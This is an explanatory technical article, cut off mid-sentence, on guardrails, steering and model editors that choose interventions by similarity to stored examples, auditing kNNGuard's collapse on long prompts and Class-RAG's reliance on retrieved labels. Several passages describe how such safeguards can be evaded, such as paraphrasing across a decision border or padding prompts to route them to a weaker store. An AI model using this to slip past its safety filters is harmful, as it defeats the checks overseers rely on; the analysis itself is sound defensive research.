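# How AI systems that choose interventions by similarity to stored examples go wrong

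## How a similarity lookup chooses an intervention, and four ways it can fail

Developers can change how a trained AI model behaves without retraining it. Such interventions include blocking a prompt before the model answers it, adding a vector to the numbers the model computes on the way to an answer, and overwriting some of those numbers. An ordinary input may need no intervention, so the system needs a rule for telling inputs apart. Some systems use similarity as the rule. For each input, they search a store of saved examples and apply the intervention, if any, that the closest examples indicate. This method is based on the k-nearest-neighbour rule, which Evelyn Fix and Joseph Hodges developed in 1951.

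Three kinds of system work this way. Guardrails check a model's inputs or outputs and can block them. Some store example prompts with labels such as "safe" and "unsafe", and give a new prompt the label of its nearest examples. Steering systems store steering vectors, or the material for computing them. They add the closest match's vector to the model's activations, which are the vectors of numbers inside the model at a given layer and token. Model editors store corrections to particular mistakes. When a new input is close to one the model once got wrong, they swap in a saved internal state.

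### From input to intervention

The lookup runs in five steps, though some systems leave out the fourth.

1. Encode the input as a vector, the query. It may be an embedding, which a separate encoder model produces to represent a text or image, or an activation from the controlled model itself.
2. Compare the query with every key. Each entry in the store pairs a key, the vector by which the system finds the entry, with a label or an intervention.
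3. Take the nearest entry, or the k nearest.
4. Apply the gate: if even the best match is too weak, leave the model alone.
5. Act on what the entries call for.

Two measures of nearness are common. Cosine similarity compares directions. For a query $q$ and a key $u$,

$$\cos(q,u)=\frac{q\cdot u}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert u\rVert},$$

where the numerator is the sum of the products of matching coordinates and the denominator multiplies the two lengths. The value is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Many papers work with the cosine distance, $1-\cos(q,u)$, so that smaller means nearer. Euclidean distance is the ordinary straight-line distance,

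$$d(q,u)=\sqrt{\sum_j (q_j-u_j)^2}.$$

If a system first scales every vector to length 1, as NVIDIA's toolkit NeMo Guardrails does, then $d^2=2(1-\cos)$, so Euclidean distance and cosine similarity rank the keys identically. Without the scaling they can disagree. For example, a query of length 3 at 28 degrees is closer in angle to a key of length 1 at 0 degrees than to a key of length 3 at 60 degrees. But its straight-line distances to those keys are 2.17 and 1.65, so a Euclidean search returns the entry at 60 degrees. Changing the measure is easy to code, but it can alter which correction an input receives. *Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022), which used Euclidean distance in a model editor, called such a change trivial.

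Either way, the method assumes that "geometric proximity reflects semantic similarity", in the words of *IDEEA* (2026), a paper on steering. Whether that holds depends on the vectors. In *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory*, Jumle (2026) found that raw keys for unrelated conversations were nearly as similar as keys for related ones, and had to rescale the activations to suppress their shared components.

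When k is greater than 1, the system has to combine several entries. For labels it holds a vote. *DINO-KNN* (2026), a method for labelling the parts of an image, gives a form that works for any number of labels. The score of label $c$ is

$$p(c)=\frac{\sum_{i\in N_k(q)} w_i\,[y_i=c]}{\sum_{i\in N_k(q)} w_i},\qquad w_i=\frac{1}{1-\cos(q,u_i)},$$

where $N_k(q)$ is the set of the k nearest entries, $y_i$ is the label of entry $i$, and the square bracket equals 1 if that label is $c$ and 0 otherwise. The highest score wins, and the weights $w_i$ let one close neighbour outvote several distant ones. The score is only a share, however, and a share carries no information about absolute distance. If all k neighbours are remote but have the same label, that label scores 1, just as it would if they were very close.

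Steering systems merge vectors instead of counting votes. *Neural Procedural Memory* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) retrieves the past tasks most similar to an agent's new one. It pools the activations saved from good and bad behaviour on those tasks, derives a single steering vector from them, and adds that vector throughout generation.

### The gate

A gate adds the idea of "too far". In its simplest form the system acts only if

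$$\max_i \cos(q,u_i)\ge\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the threshold, or, with Euclidean distance, only if the nearest key lies within some radius. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) used a cosine condition of this kind with one condition vector in place of a whole store, and reported that its effectiveness was highly sensitive to the choice of threshold, layer and direction of comparison. Two years later Jumle applied the rule to stored keys and took the threshold from ordinary text, setting it at the 95th percentile of the matches that generic prompts produce. On two Qwen3.5 language models, about 98% of replies to 50 unrelated prompts then came out token for token identical to replies without any steering. When Jumle removed the gate, only 5.7% and 10.1% did.

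A threshold of 0.8 has no fixed meaning. *Semantic Screening Guardrails*, the documentation of a product that blocks prompts close to stored "deny" examples, gives a sample threshold of 0.47. That number comes from one embedding model and one set of test texts, and the documentation warns that operators who change the model must replace it. The product has no default threshold. A companion guide, *Calibrate Semantic Screening Guardrails*, tells operators to score both texts they expect to block and texts they expect to serve, then choose a trade-off between the two groups. Jumle's percentile method uses only harmless texts. It limits how often the gate opens on ordinary text but doesn't estimate how many relevant inputs the gate will reject.

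Other systems run without a gate. In the default configuration in NVIDIA's *Embedding Search Providers*, the search threshold is "None", so an operator who wants a cut-off has to set one. Do, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Steering With Episodic Memory For Large Language Models*, blend instead of abstaining:

$$v=(1-\delta)\,v_{\text{memory}}+\delta\,v_{\text{global}},\qquad \delta=\frac{\text{mean}(d)-\min(d)}{\max(d)-\min(d)}.$$

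Here $v_{\text{memory}}$ comes from the retrieved entries, $v_{\text{global}}$ is one vector computed from all the examples, and $d$ holds the cosine distances to the retrieved entries. A new input unlike anything in the store therefore still gets steered. The uncertainty weight $\delta$ measures how spread out the retrieved entries are, not how far away they are. For example, distances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 give $\delta=0.5$, and so do distances of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9.

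### Why designers choose a lookup

The main attraction of a similarity lookup is that it can be changed quickly. *Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reported that edits to a content moderator's store took effect within minutes to hours, whereas retraining typically took several days to weeks. By July 2026, *kNNGuard* (Abdelfattah, Nasiri and Garraghan, 2026) could build the labelled store for a new domain in under 10 seconds.

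Engineers can also inspect the stored examples that determined a decision. If a guardrail blocks a harmless prompt, they can read the entries responsible and delete or relabel the bad one. They can't trace and fix an error this directly in a classifier whose knowledge is spread over millions of weights. Inspection shows which examples were nearest to the prompt, but not why the encoder placed it near them.

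Some evidence suggests that steering works better when vectors are chosen by similarity than when one vector is applied to everything. Zhao and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on four agent benchmarks. The model averaged 30.63 unaided and 36.32 with vectors retrieved for each task, while two methods that apply a fixed vector averaged 31.89 and 22.79. Putting written workflows in the prompt did slightly better than retrieving vectors, averaging 37.90.

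### A worked example in the plane

Real keys have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, but two are enough to reproduce the failures. In this example, key A is at 0 degrees, key B at 60 and key C at 150. All three have length 1, and each key's entry holds a different intervention. The gate requires a cosine of at least 0.8, which means an angle of at most 36.9 degrees.

| Query | Cosine with A | Cosine with B | Cosine with C | Result with the gate | Result without it |
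|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28° | 0.88 | 0.85 | −0.53 | A | A |
| 32° | 0.85 | 0.88 | −0.47 | B | B |
| 100° | −0.17 | 0.77 | 0.64 | nothing | B |
| 150° | −0.87 | 0.00 | 1.00 | C | C |

The border between A and B is at 30 degrees, so moving a query from 28 to 32 degrees changes which intervention is chosen. Both queries pass the gate comfortably. The gate checks only whether the best match is good enough, not whether the second-best is almost as good.

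Voting moves the borders. Suppose A is labeled "allow", B and C are labeled "block", and k is 3. For the query at 28 degrees, a plain majority vote blocks the prompt two to one, even though C is more than 90 degrees away. With the inverse-distance weights, A has 54% of the total weight, so the prompt is allowed.

### Four errors

Whether any row of the table is a mistake depends on what the input needed, and the angles do not settle that.

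A wrong firing is an intervention on an input that needed none. If the query at 100 degrees comes from a harmless request, the gate correctly prevents an intervention, and removing the gate makes B fire wrongly. The gate doesn't prevent every wrong firing, because a harmless request at 32 degrees triggers B even with the gate in place.

A missed firing occurs when an input needs an intervention but gets none. Suppose the query at 100 degrees comes from a request that B's intervention was meant for. The query is 40 degrees from B, just over the 36.9-degree limit, so the model runs without any intervention.

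A wrong entry occurs when the lookup returns a different intervention from the one the input needed. The input at 32 degrees needed the intervention saved with A, but the lookup returned B. This error can only occur when the store holds more than one intervention. In a guardrail with just two labels, picking a neighbour with the wrong label either blocks a harmless prompt, which is a wrong firing, or passes a harmful one, which is a missed firing.

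The query at 150 degrees matches C exactly, with a cosine of 1, so changing the threshold cannot improve the match. The outcome will still be bad if C's saved vector is bad. This is a wrong effect, in which the lookup returns the intended entry but the saved intervention does not do what its designers intended. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* noted in 2024 that an imperfect refusal vector may produce inconsistent refusals "even when the condition is correctly activated". Tests that only count correct retrievals will not detect this failure.

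Changing the threshold replaces some of these errors with others. At 0.75, the query at 100 degrees gets B, which fixes a missed firing or causes a wrong one, depending on the request. At 0.9, the queries at 28 and 32 degrees both get nothing, so a wrong entry at 32 degrees becomes a missed firing.

Because of this trade-off, an error rate describes a system at only one threshold. Researchers who want to judge the scores apart from the threshold often report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Suppose two harmful prompts score 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The harmful prompt scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. *Auditing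 and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (Ronchetti, 2026) uses the AUROC to avoid picking an arbitrary threshold. An operator still has to pick one, though, and at a threshold of 0.95 the detector in this example would block nothing despite its AUROC of 0.83.

### Three causes

The four errors classify outcomes. The same error can have quite different causes, so identifying it doesn't explain why the query was closer to some stored examples than to others.

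One cause is distribution shift, a systematic difference between the inputs a system receives in use and the examples in its store. Ronchetti describes a case in which the store holds short prompts and long ones land in a shifted region of activation space. In the plane, a change in how users write might rotate every query by 40 degrees. A request that belonged at 0 degrees now arrives at 40 and gets B, a wrong entry. One that belonged at 60 arrives at 100 and gets nothing, a missed firing. A harmless one that belonged at 100 arrives at 140, ten degrees from C, and causes a wrong firing. Someone who looked only at the errors might well look for three separate faults, although a single shift caused all three.

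An adversarial input is one written to get the wrong result. The attacker needs only a single query that crosses a border, not a general shift in the inputs. Suppose a harmful request is inside B's region at 95 degrees but outside it at 97. The attacker can't set the angle directly, and has to find a paraphrase that moves the query those two degrees while still making the same request. Average accuracy on ordinary traffic is a poor guide to how hard that is, because ordinary users aren't searching for the border.

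A coverage gap is a kind of input for which the store has no suitable entry. It can exist from the first day, without an attack or any change in traffic. The example has a gap between 187 and 323 degrees, where no key is close enough to pass the gate. A request at 250 degrees that needs an intervention gets none. Without the gate, it would get C, the nearest of the three, at a cosine of −0.17. In practice, language can cause such gaps, and *Semantic Screening Guardrails* advises operators to write their deny examples in the languages that callers use.

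## A guardrail with short reference examples meets long prompts

kNNGuard is a guardrail that decides whether to block a prompt by comparing it with 100 stored ones. Abdelfattah and colleagues, a team from the security company Mindgard and Lancaster University, released it in July 2026. In November Ronchetti tested it on inputs of different lengths. On the longest, the part of the system that compares activations ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones little more often than a coin toss would. This is the distribution shift mentioned in the previous section, with short prompts in the store and long ones in use, and the measurements show where in the lookup the trouble starts. In one of the two tasks, though, the long inputs probably differed from the store in more than length.

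### How kNNGuard scores a prompt

The store holds 50 prompts that the guardrail should allow and 50 that it should reject. A language model with frozen weights processes each one, usually after a system prompt with instructions to classify the text as on-topic or off-topic. kNNGuard discards the model's answer and saves the activation at the last token (a token is a word or a piece of one). In models of this type, only that activation can depend on the whole text. The standard set-up saves activations from nine layers spaced evenly through the network, so each stored prompt has nine keys and a new prompt yields nine queries.

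Before comparing anything, kNNGuard rescales each coordinate $j$ of an activation $h$:

$$\tilde h_j=\frac{h_j-\mu_j}{\sigma_j}.$$

Here $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are the mean and standard deviation of that coordinate over the 100 stored prompts at that layer. kNNGuard then scales the whole vector to length 1. It processes each new prompt the same way, using the stored prompts' means and standard deviations. The new prompt is therefore compared with the stored prompts in a space whose origin and units they also set.

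At each layer $\ell$, the 13 entries with the smallest cosine distance vote, with the inverse-distance weights described in the previous section. The result is a score $s_\ell$ between 0 (allow) and 1 (reject). Some layers separate the two kinds of prompt better than others, so kNNGuard weights them by

$$J_\ell=\frac{\lVert m_1-m_0\rVert^2}{W_\ell},\qquad \alpha_\ell=\frac{e^{J_\ell}}{\sum_r e^{J_r}},\qquad s_{\text{act}}=\sum_\ell \alpha_\ell s_\ell.$$

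The vectors $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the average rescaled activations of the allowed and the rejected entries, before the scaling to length 1. $W_\ell$ adds up the mean squared distance of each class's entries from their own average. The weighting favors good layers mildly, giving a layer with $J=0.5$ about 1.5 times the weight of a layer with $J=0.1$.

A second branch uses only the prompt's text. A small sentence encoder, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, turns each prompt into one embedding of 384 numbers, and the same kind of vote gives a score $s_{\text{emb}}$. kNNGuard then combines the two branches by confidence, which it defines as the distance of a score from 0.5. If one branch's confidence is higher by more than 0.1, kNNGuard uses only that branch's score. Otherwise it averages the two scores, weighted by confidence. For example, if the first branch scores 0.95 and the second 0.40, the result is 0.95.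 If they score 0.70 and 0.35, their confidences are 0.20 and 0.15, which differ by less than 0.1, so the result is the weighted average, 0.55.

Confidence here measures only how one-sided the neighbours' vote is, so distant neighbours that agree produce as much confidence as close ones. kNNGuard has no check that makes it abstain when every neighbour is far away.

### Results on the original benchmarks

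Abdelfattah and colleagues tested the fused system in six domains and reported an average F1 of 87.4%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged prompts that needed a flag) and recall (the share of prompts needing a flag that got one). The system's false-alarm and miss rates added up to 26.3%, and it took about 47 milliseconds per prompt. Llama Nemotron Topic Guard V1, a language model that NVIDIA fine-tuned as a classifier, had an F1 of 82.7% and error rates that added up to 44.2%, and it took 126 milliseconds per prompt. The comparison is loose because the team scored each rival only on the domains relevant to it.

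The 87.4% average combines two quite different levels of performance. For identifying topics, F1 was 99.1% on coding instructions, 99.3% on code outputs and 95.3% on medical prompts. If the average is a plain mean of the six domains, the other three (general safety, jailbreaks and prompt injection) averaged about 77%. In those three, people write prompts to evade detection, sometimes using types of attack that are missing from the stored examples.

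### What happened to long inputs

Ronchetti ran kNNGuard with its original settings on two open models of about 4 billion parameters, Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-4-E4B-it. One task was to detect harmful content in Aegis-2.0, NVIDIA's dataset of safe and unsafe prompts. The other was to detect hallucinations in HaluBench, from the company Patronus AI. Each HaluBench item has a passage, a question and an answer, and the guardrail has to reject answers that the passage doesn't support.

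The stores contained only texts of up to 256 tokens. The test inputs fell into three groups: short (up to 256 tokens, 300 inputs), medium (257 to 1,000 tokens, 260 to 300 inputs) and long (1,001 to 6,459 tokens, 248 to 300 inputs). For HaluBench, Ronchetti excluded every test item that shared a passage or question with the store, so the short-input scores don't come from repetition.

| Task and model | Activation branch: short | medium | long | Fused score: short | medium | long |
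|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content, Qwen | 0.777 | 0.736 | 0.587 | 0.810 | 0.806 | 0.755 |
| Harmful content, Gemma | 0.706 | 0.628 | 0.521 | 0.746 | 0.741 | 0.687 |
| Hallucinations, Qwen | 0.995 | 0.725 | 0.598 | 0.995 | 0.724 | 0.598 |
| Hallucinations, Gemma | 0.992 | 0.695 | 0.513 | 0.992 | 0.692 | 0.517 |

Averaged over the two models, the activation branch's AUROC fell from 0.742 on short inputs to 0.554 on long ones for harmful content, and from 0.994 to 0.556 for hallucinations. The 95% interval for the 0.554 runs from 0.501 to 0.601, which barely excludes 0.5, the AUROC of random guessing.

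An operator who watched only the fused score on harmful content would have missed most of this failure. The fused score fell by about 0.06 on each model while the activation branch fell by 0.19, because the embedding branch still scored 0.811 and 0.758 on long prompts. The failure still hurt the fused score, which was lower than the embedding branch's score by 0.056 on Qwen and 0.071 on Gemma. The activation branch was nearly uninformative, but its votes were often one-sided enough to override or dilute those of the embedding branch.

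### Three causes

The first cause Ronchetti gives is activation drift, in which last-token activations move as the text gets longer. On HaluBench, Ronchetti compared the average activation of the store's allowed entries with that of allowed test inputs. The cosine similarity on Qwen was 0.840 for short inputs, 0.179 for medium ones and 0.255 for long ones, and on Gemma it was 0.910, 0.063 and 0.248. The average distance to the 13 nearest entries rose from 0.706 to 0.869 on Qwen and from 0.676 to 0.842 on Gemma. A cosine distance of 0.869 is an angle of about 82 degrees, so even the nearest entries were almost at right angles to the query.

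To see why this hurts the vote, suppose allowed entries lie at (−1, 0) and rejected ones at (1, 0), in opposite directions from the store's average. If length adds 3 to the second coordinate of every new input, allowed inputs land at (−1, 3) and rejected ones at (1, 3), only 37 degrees apart instead of 180. Each is still slightly closer to its own side, with a cosine of 0.32, compared with −0.32 for the other side. In a real store, entries vary across thousands of coordinates, and that variation can easily outweigh the smaller margin. Rescaling can't help, because it subtracts the average of short prompts.

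Ronchetti cites *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) for the general claim that activations shift with length. The paper studies probes, small classifiers trained on activations, that detect malicious instructions hidden in the documents an AI agent reads. A classifier that used no activations, only seven numbers about position in the conversation and text length, scored an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 on the usual test. This shows that a detector can pass the test by tracking length and position, but it doesn't show how far activations drift as a prompt grows. The evidence for that drift here is mainly Ronchetti's own similarity figures.

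The second cause is that the sentence encoder discards everything after 256 tokens. HaluBench inputs put the passage first, so the question and answer come after the cut in 61% to 66% of medium inputs and in all the long ones. The embedding branch then judges these answers without having them in its input. Truncation does little damage on harmful content, because the harmful subject usually runs through the whole prompt. On Qwen, embeddings of the first, middle and last 256 tokens of long prompts scored 0.827, 0.834 and 0.808.

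The third cause is that one vector represents a long text. A single unsafe sentence or wrong fact may leave little trace in the last token's activation after several thousand tokens of ordinary material. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar weakness in probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers made long attacks by inserting harmful requests among whole code repositories. A probe that averaged its score over all tokens missed 13.7% of short attacks and 99.1% of long ones. Another probe, which used the highest score from any ten-token window, missed 8.6% of short attacks and 3.0% of long ones. These are miss rates at a fixed threshold, so they can't be compared with AUROCs, and the probes are trained classifiers that don't use stored examples. But because the long inputs were made by adding text around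 a request, the result isolates the effect of length better than a comparison of naturally short and long documents does.

Keeping the highest score also has a drawback, because a longer text has more chances to produce a stray high value. One of the Gemini probes that caught every long attack also flagged 82% of long harmless prompts.

### Repairs that help one task and harm another

Ronchetti tried several repairs that need no training. One uses a mixed store with 25 short and 25 long entries per class, where "long" means over 512 tokens. Length routing keeps two full stores, each with its own mean, spread and layer weights. Inputs of up to 256 tokens go to the short store and all others to the long one. Window pooling reads the activation at every 256th token, scores each against the store and averages the two highest scores. The model already computes these activations while processing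 the prompt, so window pooling doesn't require another run.

The AUROCs of the activation branch, averaged over the two models, were as follows.

| Store | Harmful, medium | Harmful, long | Hallucination, medium | Hallucination, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short entries only | 0.682 | 0.554 | 0.710 | 0.556 |
| Mixed lengths | 0.716 | 0.672 | 0.853 | 0.570 |
| Separate stores by length | 0.782 | 0.722 | 0.649 | 0.607 |
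| Separate stores with window pooling | 0.808 | 0.828 | 0.632 | 0.562 |

Every step helped on harmful content. Separate stores and window pooling together raised the activation branch's score on long prompts from 0.554 to 0.828, and separate stores did not change scores on short prompts. The mixed store lowered the fused score on short prompts from 0.810 to 0.791 on Qwen and from 0.746 to 0.700 on Gemma, because a single mean and spread now had to describe two clusters of activations.

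However, the best activation branch did not give the best guardrail. The fused score on long harmful content peaked at 0.886, with separate stores and the original encoder. Ronchetti also replaced that encoder with Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, which accepts up to 32,768 tokens. This removed the truncation but lowered the embedding branch's score from 0.894 to 0.847. The old encoder had cut both stored and new prompts to 256 tokens, which happened to keep their lengths comparable. The new one compared stored prompts of over 512 tokens with test prompts of up to 6,459, each encoded as one vector. Even after window pooling, the fused score was only 0.853.

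Window pooling made results on hallucinations worse because the answer comes at the end of the text. The model computes each activation only from the tokens up to that point, so the activations at tokens 256, 512 and so on contain no information about an answer that hasn't yet appeared. Pooling therefore added scores from positions where there was no answer to check.

Length routing failed on medium inputs, where hallucination detection fell to 0.649, from 0.710 with no repair. A mixed store scored 0.853. The confidence intervals for 0.649 and 0.710 overlap, so routing may have made no difference there, but the gap between routing and the mixed store is far too wide to be chance.

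The routing rule selects which examples count as similar to the input by token count alone, before any vectors are compared. Going from 256 to 257 tokens switches the input to a completely different set of entries, with a different origin and different units. If a good match is in the other store, voting among the new entries can't recover it. There is also a gap between the lengths the two stores cover. The long store starts above 512 tokens, so an input of 300 tokens is compared only with much longer entries. Ronchetti attributes the advantage of the mixed store to this gap. A mixed store selects entries by distance instead, but its statistics are blurred. Routing by length also creates a security problem, since whoever writes a prompt can pad it to pick the weaker store.

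Ronchetti nevertheless recommends length routing by default, and attributes the 0.853 to "length-matched" activations, although it came from the mixed store. The recommendation fits the results for harmful content, but not for hallucination detection on medium-length texts, where changing nothing would have worked better.

### Why sentence embeddings miss hallucinations

Truncation explains only part of the embedding branch's trouble detecting hallucinations. On short inputs, which the encoder doesn't truncate, the branch still scored between 0.513 and 0.523. It stayed near chance at every length, even when Ronchetti used the long-context encoder and attached the question and answer to every chunk of the passage.

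This happens because such a vector mostly reflects the words and subject of the input. If a passage dates a treaty to 1848, the answers "1848" and "1849" produce almost the same embedding. Both inputs then have the same neighbours, perhaps other items about treaties, and whether those stored answers were right doesn't show whether this one is. The language model can do better because it processes the answer and the passage together, with an instruction to check one against the other, and its last activation can reflect the result.

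Embeddings still perform poorly when the answer is compared directly with its own source, which ought to be easier. Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, set detectors to catch about 95% of hallucinations and counted how many correct answers they also flagged. When Sinha made false answers by swapping in answers to other questions, a combination of embedding and textual-entailment scores flagged no correct answers. On real ChatGPT errors from the HaluEval dataset, the same combination flagged every correct answer, as did cosine similarity alone. A language model acting as judge flagged 7%. The judge caught only 67% of the hallucinations, which makes its false-positive rate look better in this comparison, but Sinha estimated that embeddings would still flag 78% of correct answers at about that catch rate.

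Because of this, fusion hurts kNNGuard's performance. With separate stores, the activation branch scored 0.607 on long hallucination inputs, while the fused score was 0.515. Ronchetti recommends switching off the embedding branch for this task, and these results support that.

### Length or a change of source

The hallucination tests varied the source of the stored examples as well as their length. Ronchetti drew the short store entirely from HaluEval, one of the six datasets in HaluBench, and the long store from two others, PubMedQA (biomedical questions) and RAGTruth (errors by several language models). The audit doesn't report which datasets supplied each group of test inputs. If the datasets differ in typical length, as the choice of stores suggests, many of the long inputs also differed from the short store in subject, style and type of error.

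HaluEval is also an awkward starting point because its false answers tend to be longer than its true ones. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found the same pattern in answers by Llama and Mistral models to other question sets. In *judging by the cover*, an audit of fifteen datasets, a classifier restricted to surface cues reached an AUROC of 0.973 on HaluEval's question-answering part, mainly by using answer length. A vote among neighbours uses whatever feature separates the labels, so the activation branch's 0.994 on short inputs may also come partly from answer length, a cue that could be weaker or absent in the other datasets. No one has shown that kNNGuard uses this cue, but a near-perfect score on data where length helps reveal the label is weak evidence that it can check facts.

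Length alone also doesn't explain the similarity figures well. On both models, the long inputs were on average more similar to the stored examples than the medium ones were, at 0.255 against 0.179 on Qwen and 0.248 against 0.063 on Gemma. If activations only drifted further from the store as texts grew, the long inputs would have been less similar, so some other difference between the groups must have contributed. Detection was still worse on the long inputs, which points to dilution in a single vector as well as drift.

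A change of dataset can cause this kind of damage by itself. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) reports that probes could partly separate correct from incorrect answers using a model's activations when the training and test data matched, but largely failed when they had been trained on a different task. New probes trained on each dataset still worked, so the information was present but lay in a different direction.

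The test on harmful content is the best evidence that length matters despite the change of datasets in the hallucination test. Both the store and the test inputs came from Aegis-2.0, and the activation branch still lost 0.188 of AUROC between short and long prompts. It lost more on hallucinations, 0.438, but it also started from a higher score there. As a share of its margin over chance, the loss was 78% on harmful content and 89% on hallucinations. Long prompts in Aegis-2.0 may also differ from short ones in kind, so this comparison doesn't fully isolate length, but it makes it hard to attribute the whole failure to a change of datasets. A reasonable reading is that length accounts for much of the fall in both tasks, and that HaluEval made the hallucination branch look stronger on short inputs than it was.

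Separating the two effects would require a test that varies them independently. It could score HaluEval items padded with irrelevant text to 2,000 tokens, and short PubMedQA items, against the same short HaluEval store. Kale and Vishwanath built similar controls by pairing each attack with the same moment of the same task without the injected text. At the default threshold, standard probes flagged a median of 80% of these harmless twins. After the researchers added twins and harmless look-alikes to the training data, the figure was 17% in applications the probes had already been trained on. A store could likewise pair each rejected entry with an allowed entry of the same length, source and format, so that none of those features could decide the vote.

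## A content moderator that reads retrieved examples

kNNGuard turns the labels of the nearest stored prompts directly into a score. Class-RAG, which Meta's researchers described in 2024, instead shows the stored examples to a language model, which makes the decision. The judging model can overrule a bad match, but it can also overrule a good one. Chen and colleagues tested what happens when missing examples are added to the store, and what happens when every label in it is wrong.

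### How Class-RAG reaches a verdict

The team built the store from CoPro, a dataset of unsafe prompts and harmless rewrites of them. They grouped the safe training prompts on each concept into seven clusters, did the same for the unsafe ones, and kept the most central prompt of each cluster. This reduced 61,128 prompts to 3,484 safe and 3,566 unsafe entries. A large language model, Llama 3 70B, then wrote a short explanation of each entry's label.

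For each new prompt, an encoder called DRAGON RoBERTa computes an embedding, and the system retrieves the two nearest safe entries and the two nearest unsafe ones by Euclidean distance. A smaller model, Llama 3 8B, receives the prompt and the four examples with their labels and explanations. The team fine-tuned it to answer "safe" or "unsafe" first, then cite examples and give reasons. In use, it generates only the first word, and the probability it gives to "unsafe" is the score.

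A vote among these four entries would always end two to two, so the verdict depends on how the judging model compares the texts. Unlike a vote, this method keeps unsafe entries from crowding out safe ones when the store holds far more of them. But Class-RAG sets no minimum similarity for retrieval. A prompt unlike anything in the store still arrives with two unsafe examples attached, and the judging model isn't told how similar they are to the prompt.

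The retrieved texts can be very similar. In one of the paper's training examples, the new prompt is about a surgeon's steady hand guiding a scalpel. The nearest unsafe entry says nearly the same thing, with the explanation that surgery may "trigger or glorify self-harm behaviors". The nearest safe entry is about a surgeon's "confident hand" and a scalpel. The correct answer in the training data is "unsafe" and cites the unsafe entry. These texts don't seem to differ in harm, so examples like this mostly train the model to copy the label of the closest match.

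### What matching examples buy

The store made no visible difference on CoPro's own test prompts. Class-RAG had an AUPRC of 1.000, and so did the same Llama model fine-tuned without retrieval. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, averages a detector's precision over all levels of recall. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores about the share of positive cases in the data.

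I2P++ was much harder. It mixes unsafe prompts for image generators with captions of ordinary photographs, which the team assumed to be safe. About 16% of its prompts are unsafe, so random guessing would score about 0.16. The model without retrieval scored 0.165 and Class-RAG scored 0.229. The team then added 1,691 entries to the store, without retraining anything, and Class-RAG's score rose to 0.791.

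They also tried smaller additions and repeated each test on prompts altered in eight ways, including typos, extra spaces and look-alike characters. Unsafe Diffusion (UD) is a second outside dataset that is more similar to CoPro.

| Entries added | I2P++, original prompts | I2P++, average of original and altered | UD, average of original and altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.229 | 0.235 | 0.914 |
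| 212 | 0.548 | 0.501 | 0.959 |
| 425 | 0.634 | 0.554 | 0.963 |
| 850 | 0.685 | 0.577 | 0.964 |
| 1,691 | 0.791 | 0.677 | 0.974 |

(One of the paper's tables prints 0.912 where this one has 0.677. The rows of that table average 0.68, and the text also gives 0.677.)

The first 212 entries brought more than half of the gain on the original I2P++ prompts, which is encouraging for an operator who knows what the store lacks. But the added entries came from the validation splits of I2P++ and UD, the same two datasets that supplied the test prompts. In I2P++, every safe prompt is a photo caption and every unsafe one comes from a different collection, so a new caption can retrieve helpful examples just by resembling other captions, whatever it is about. The rise to 0.791 therefore shows how much it helps to store examples of the kind of prompts the system is about to receive. It doesn't show how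 the system would handle a kind of harm with no examples in the store.

Retrieving more examples also raised the scores, though by smaller amounts each time. With the full store and equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples, the I2P++ average was 0.303 with no examples, 0.632 with two, 0.677 with four, 0.715 with six and 0.721 with eight. Each extra example lengthens the judging model's input and so adds computation, whereas a larger store adds little.

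The system averaged 0.303 on I2P++ with no examples, but only 0.235 with four examples from the original store. Its UD score was also lower with examples (0.914) than without them (0.932). If the experiments with and without examples used the same fine-tuned model, as the paper's description suggests, then poorly matched examples were worse than none.

One of the paper's evaluation prompts gives an idea of why. It is a harmless caption about a clock tower, with stray spaces in its words. The four examples retrieved for it don't help to judge it. The two unsafe ones are about a "weathered graybeard" and an "old fart", and the two safe ones are about a dancer at a festival and a giggling child. The explanation stored with the graybeard example is just an error message from the system that was supposed to write it.

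Retrieval helped only modestly against the eight alterations. On CoPro's test prompts, Class-RAG averaged 0.938, compared with 0.908 for the model without retrieval. On the dataset's out-of-distribution prompts, the averages were 0.920 and 0.915. The alterations were also mechanical, and a person searching for a prompt that gets past the moderator would be a harder test.

### Entries with the wrong label

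Chen and colleagues tested whether the judging model follows its examples by swapping every label in the original store and removing the explanations. The verdict changed to "unsafe" for 99.49% of the safe test prompts, but to "safe" for only 12.29% of the unsafe ones. They attribute the difference to Llama 3's safety training, which they say taught the model to recognise harmful content regardless of the examples.

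The effect of a mislabelled entry therefore depends on the direction of the mistake. A harmless text stored as "unsafe" can make the moderator wrongly flag similar prompts, but a harmful text stored as "safe" usually won't make it miss a harmful prompt, because the judging model flags the prompt anyway. The test exaggerates both effects because all four examples had the wrong label, while a single bad entry would normally appear with three correct ones. The test also removed the examples' explanations, which may have affected the results.

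The same asymmetry makes false alarms harder to fix than missed attacks. Adding a wrongly blocked prompt to the store as "safe" may not help, because the model mostly ignored "safe" labels when it disagreed with them. If a bad "unsafe" entry caused the block, deleting or relabelling that entry should work. If the judging model would have blocked the prompt without any examples, new entries may achieve little, and the model may need retraining. An operator can tell the two cases apart by rerunning the prompt without the retrieved examples. Chen and colleagues list better use of safe examples as future work.

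More recent systems try to limit the influence of a single wrong label. In *LiSA* (2026), Kim, Miculicich and colleagues at Google and Seoul National University turn users' reports of mistakes into general rules, each of which recommends allowing or refusing. For each rule the system counts the cases that support it, $s$, and those that contradict it, $c$. It shows the rule to the judging model only if

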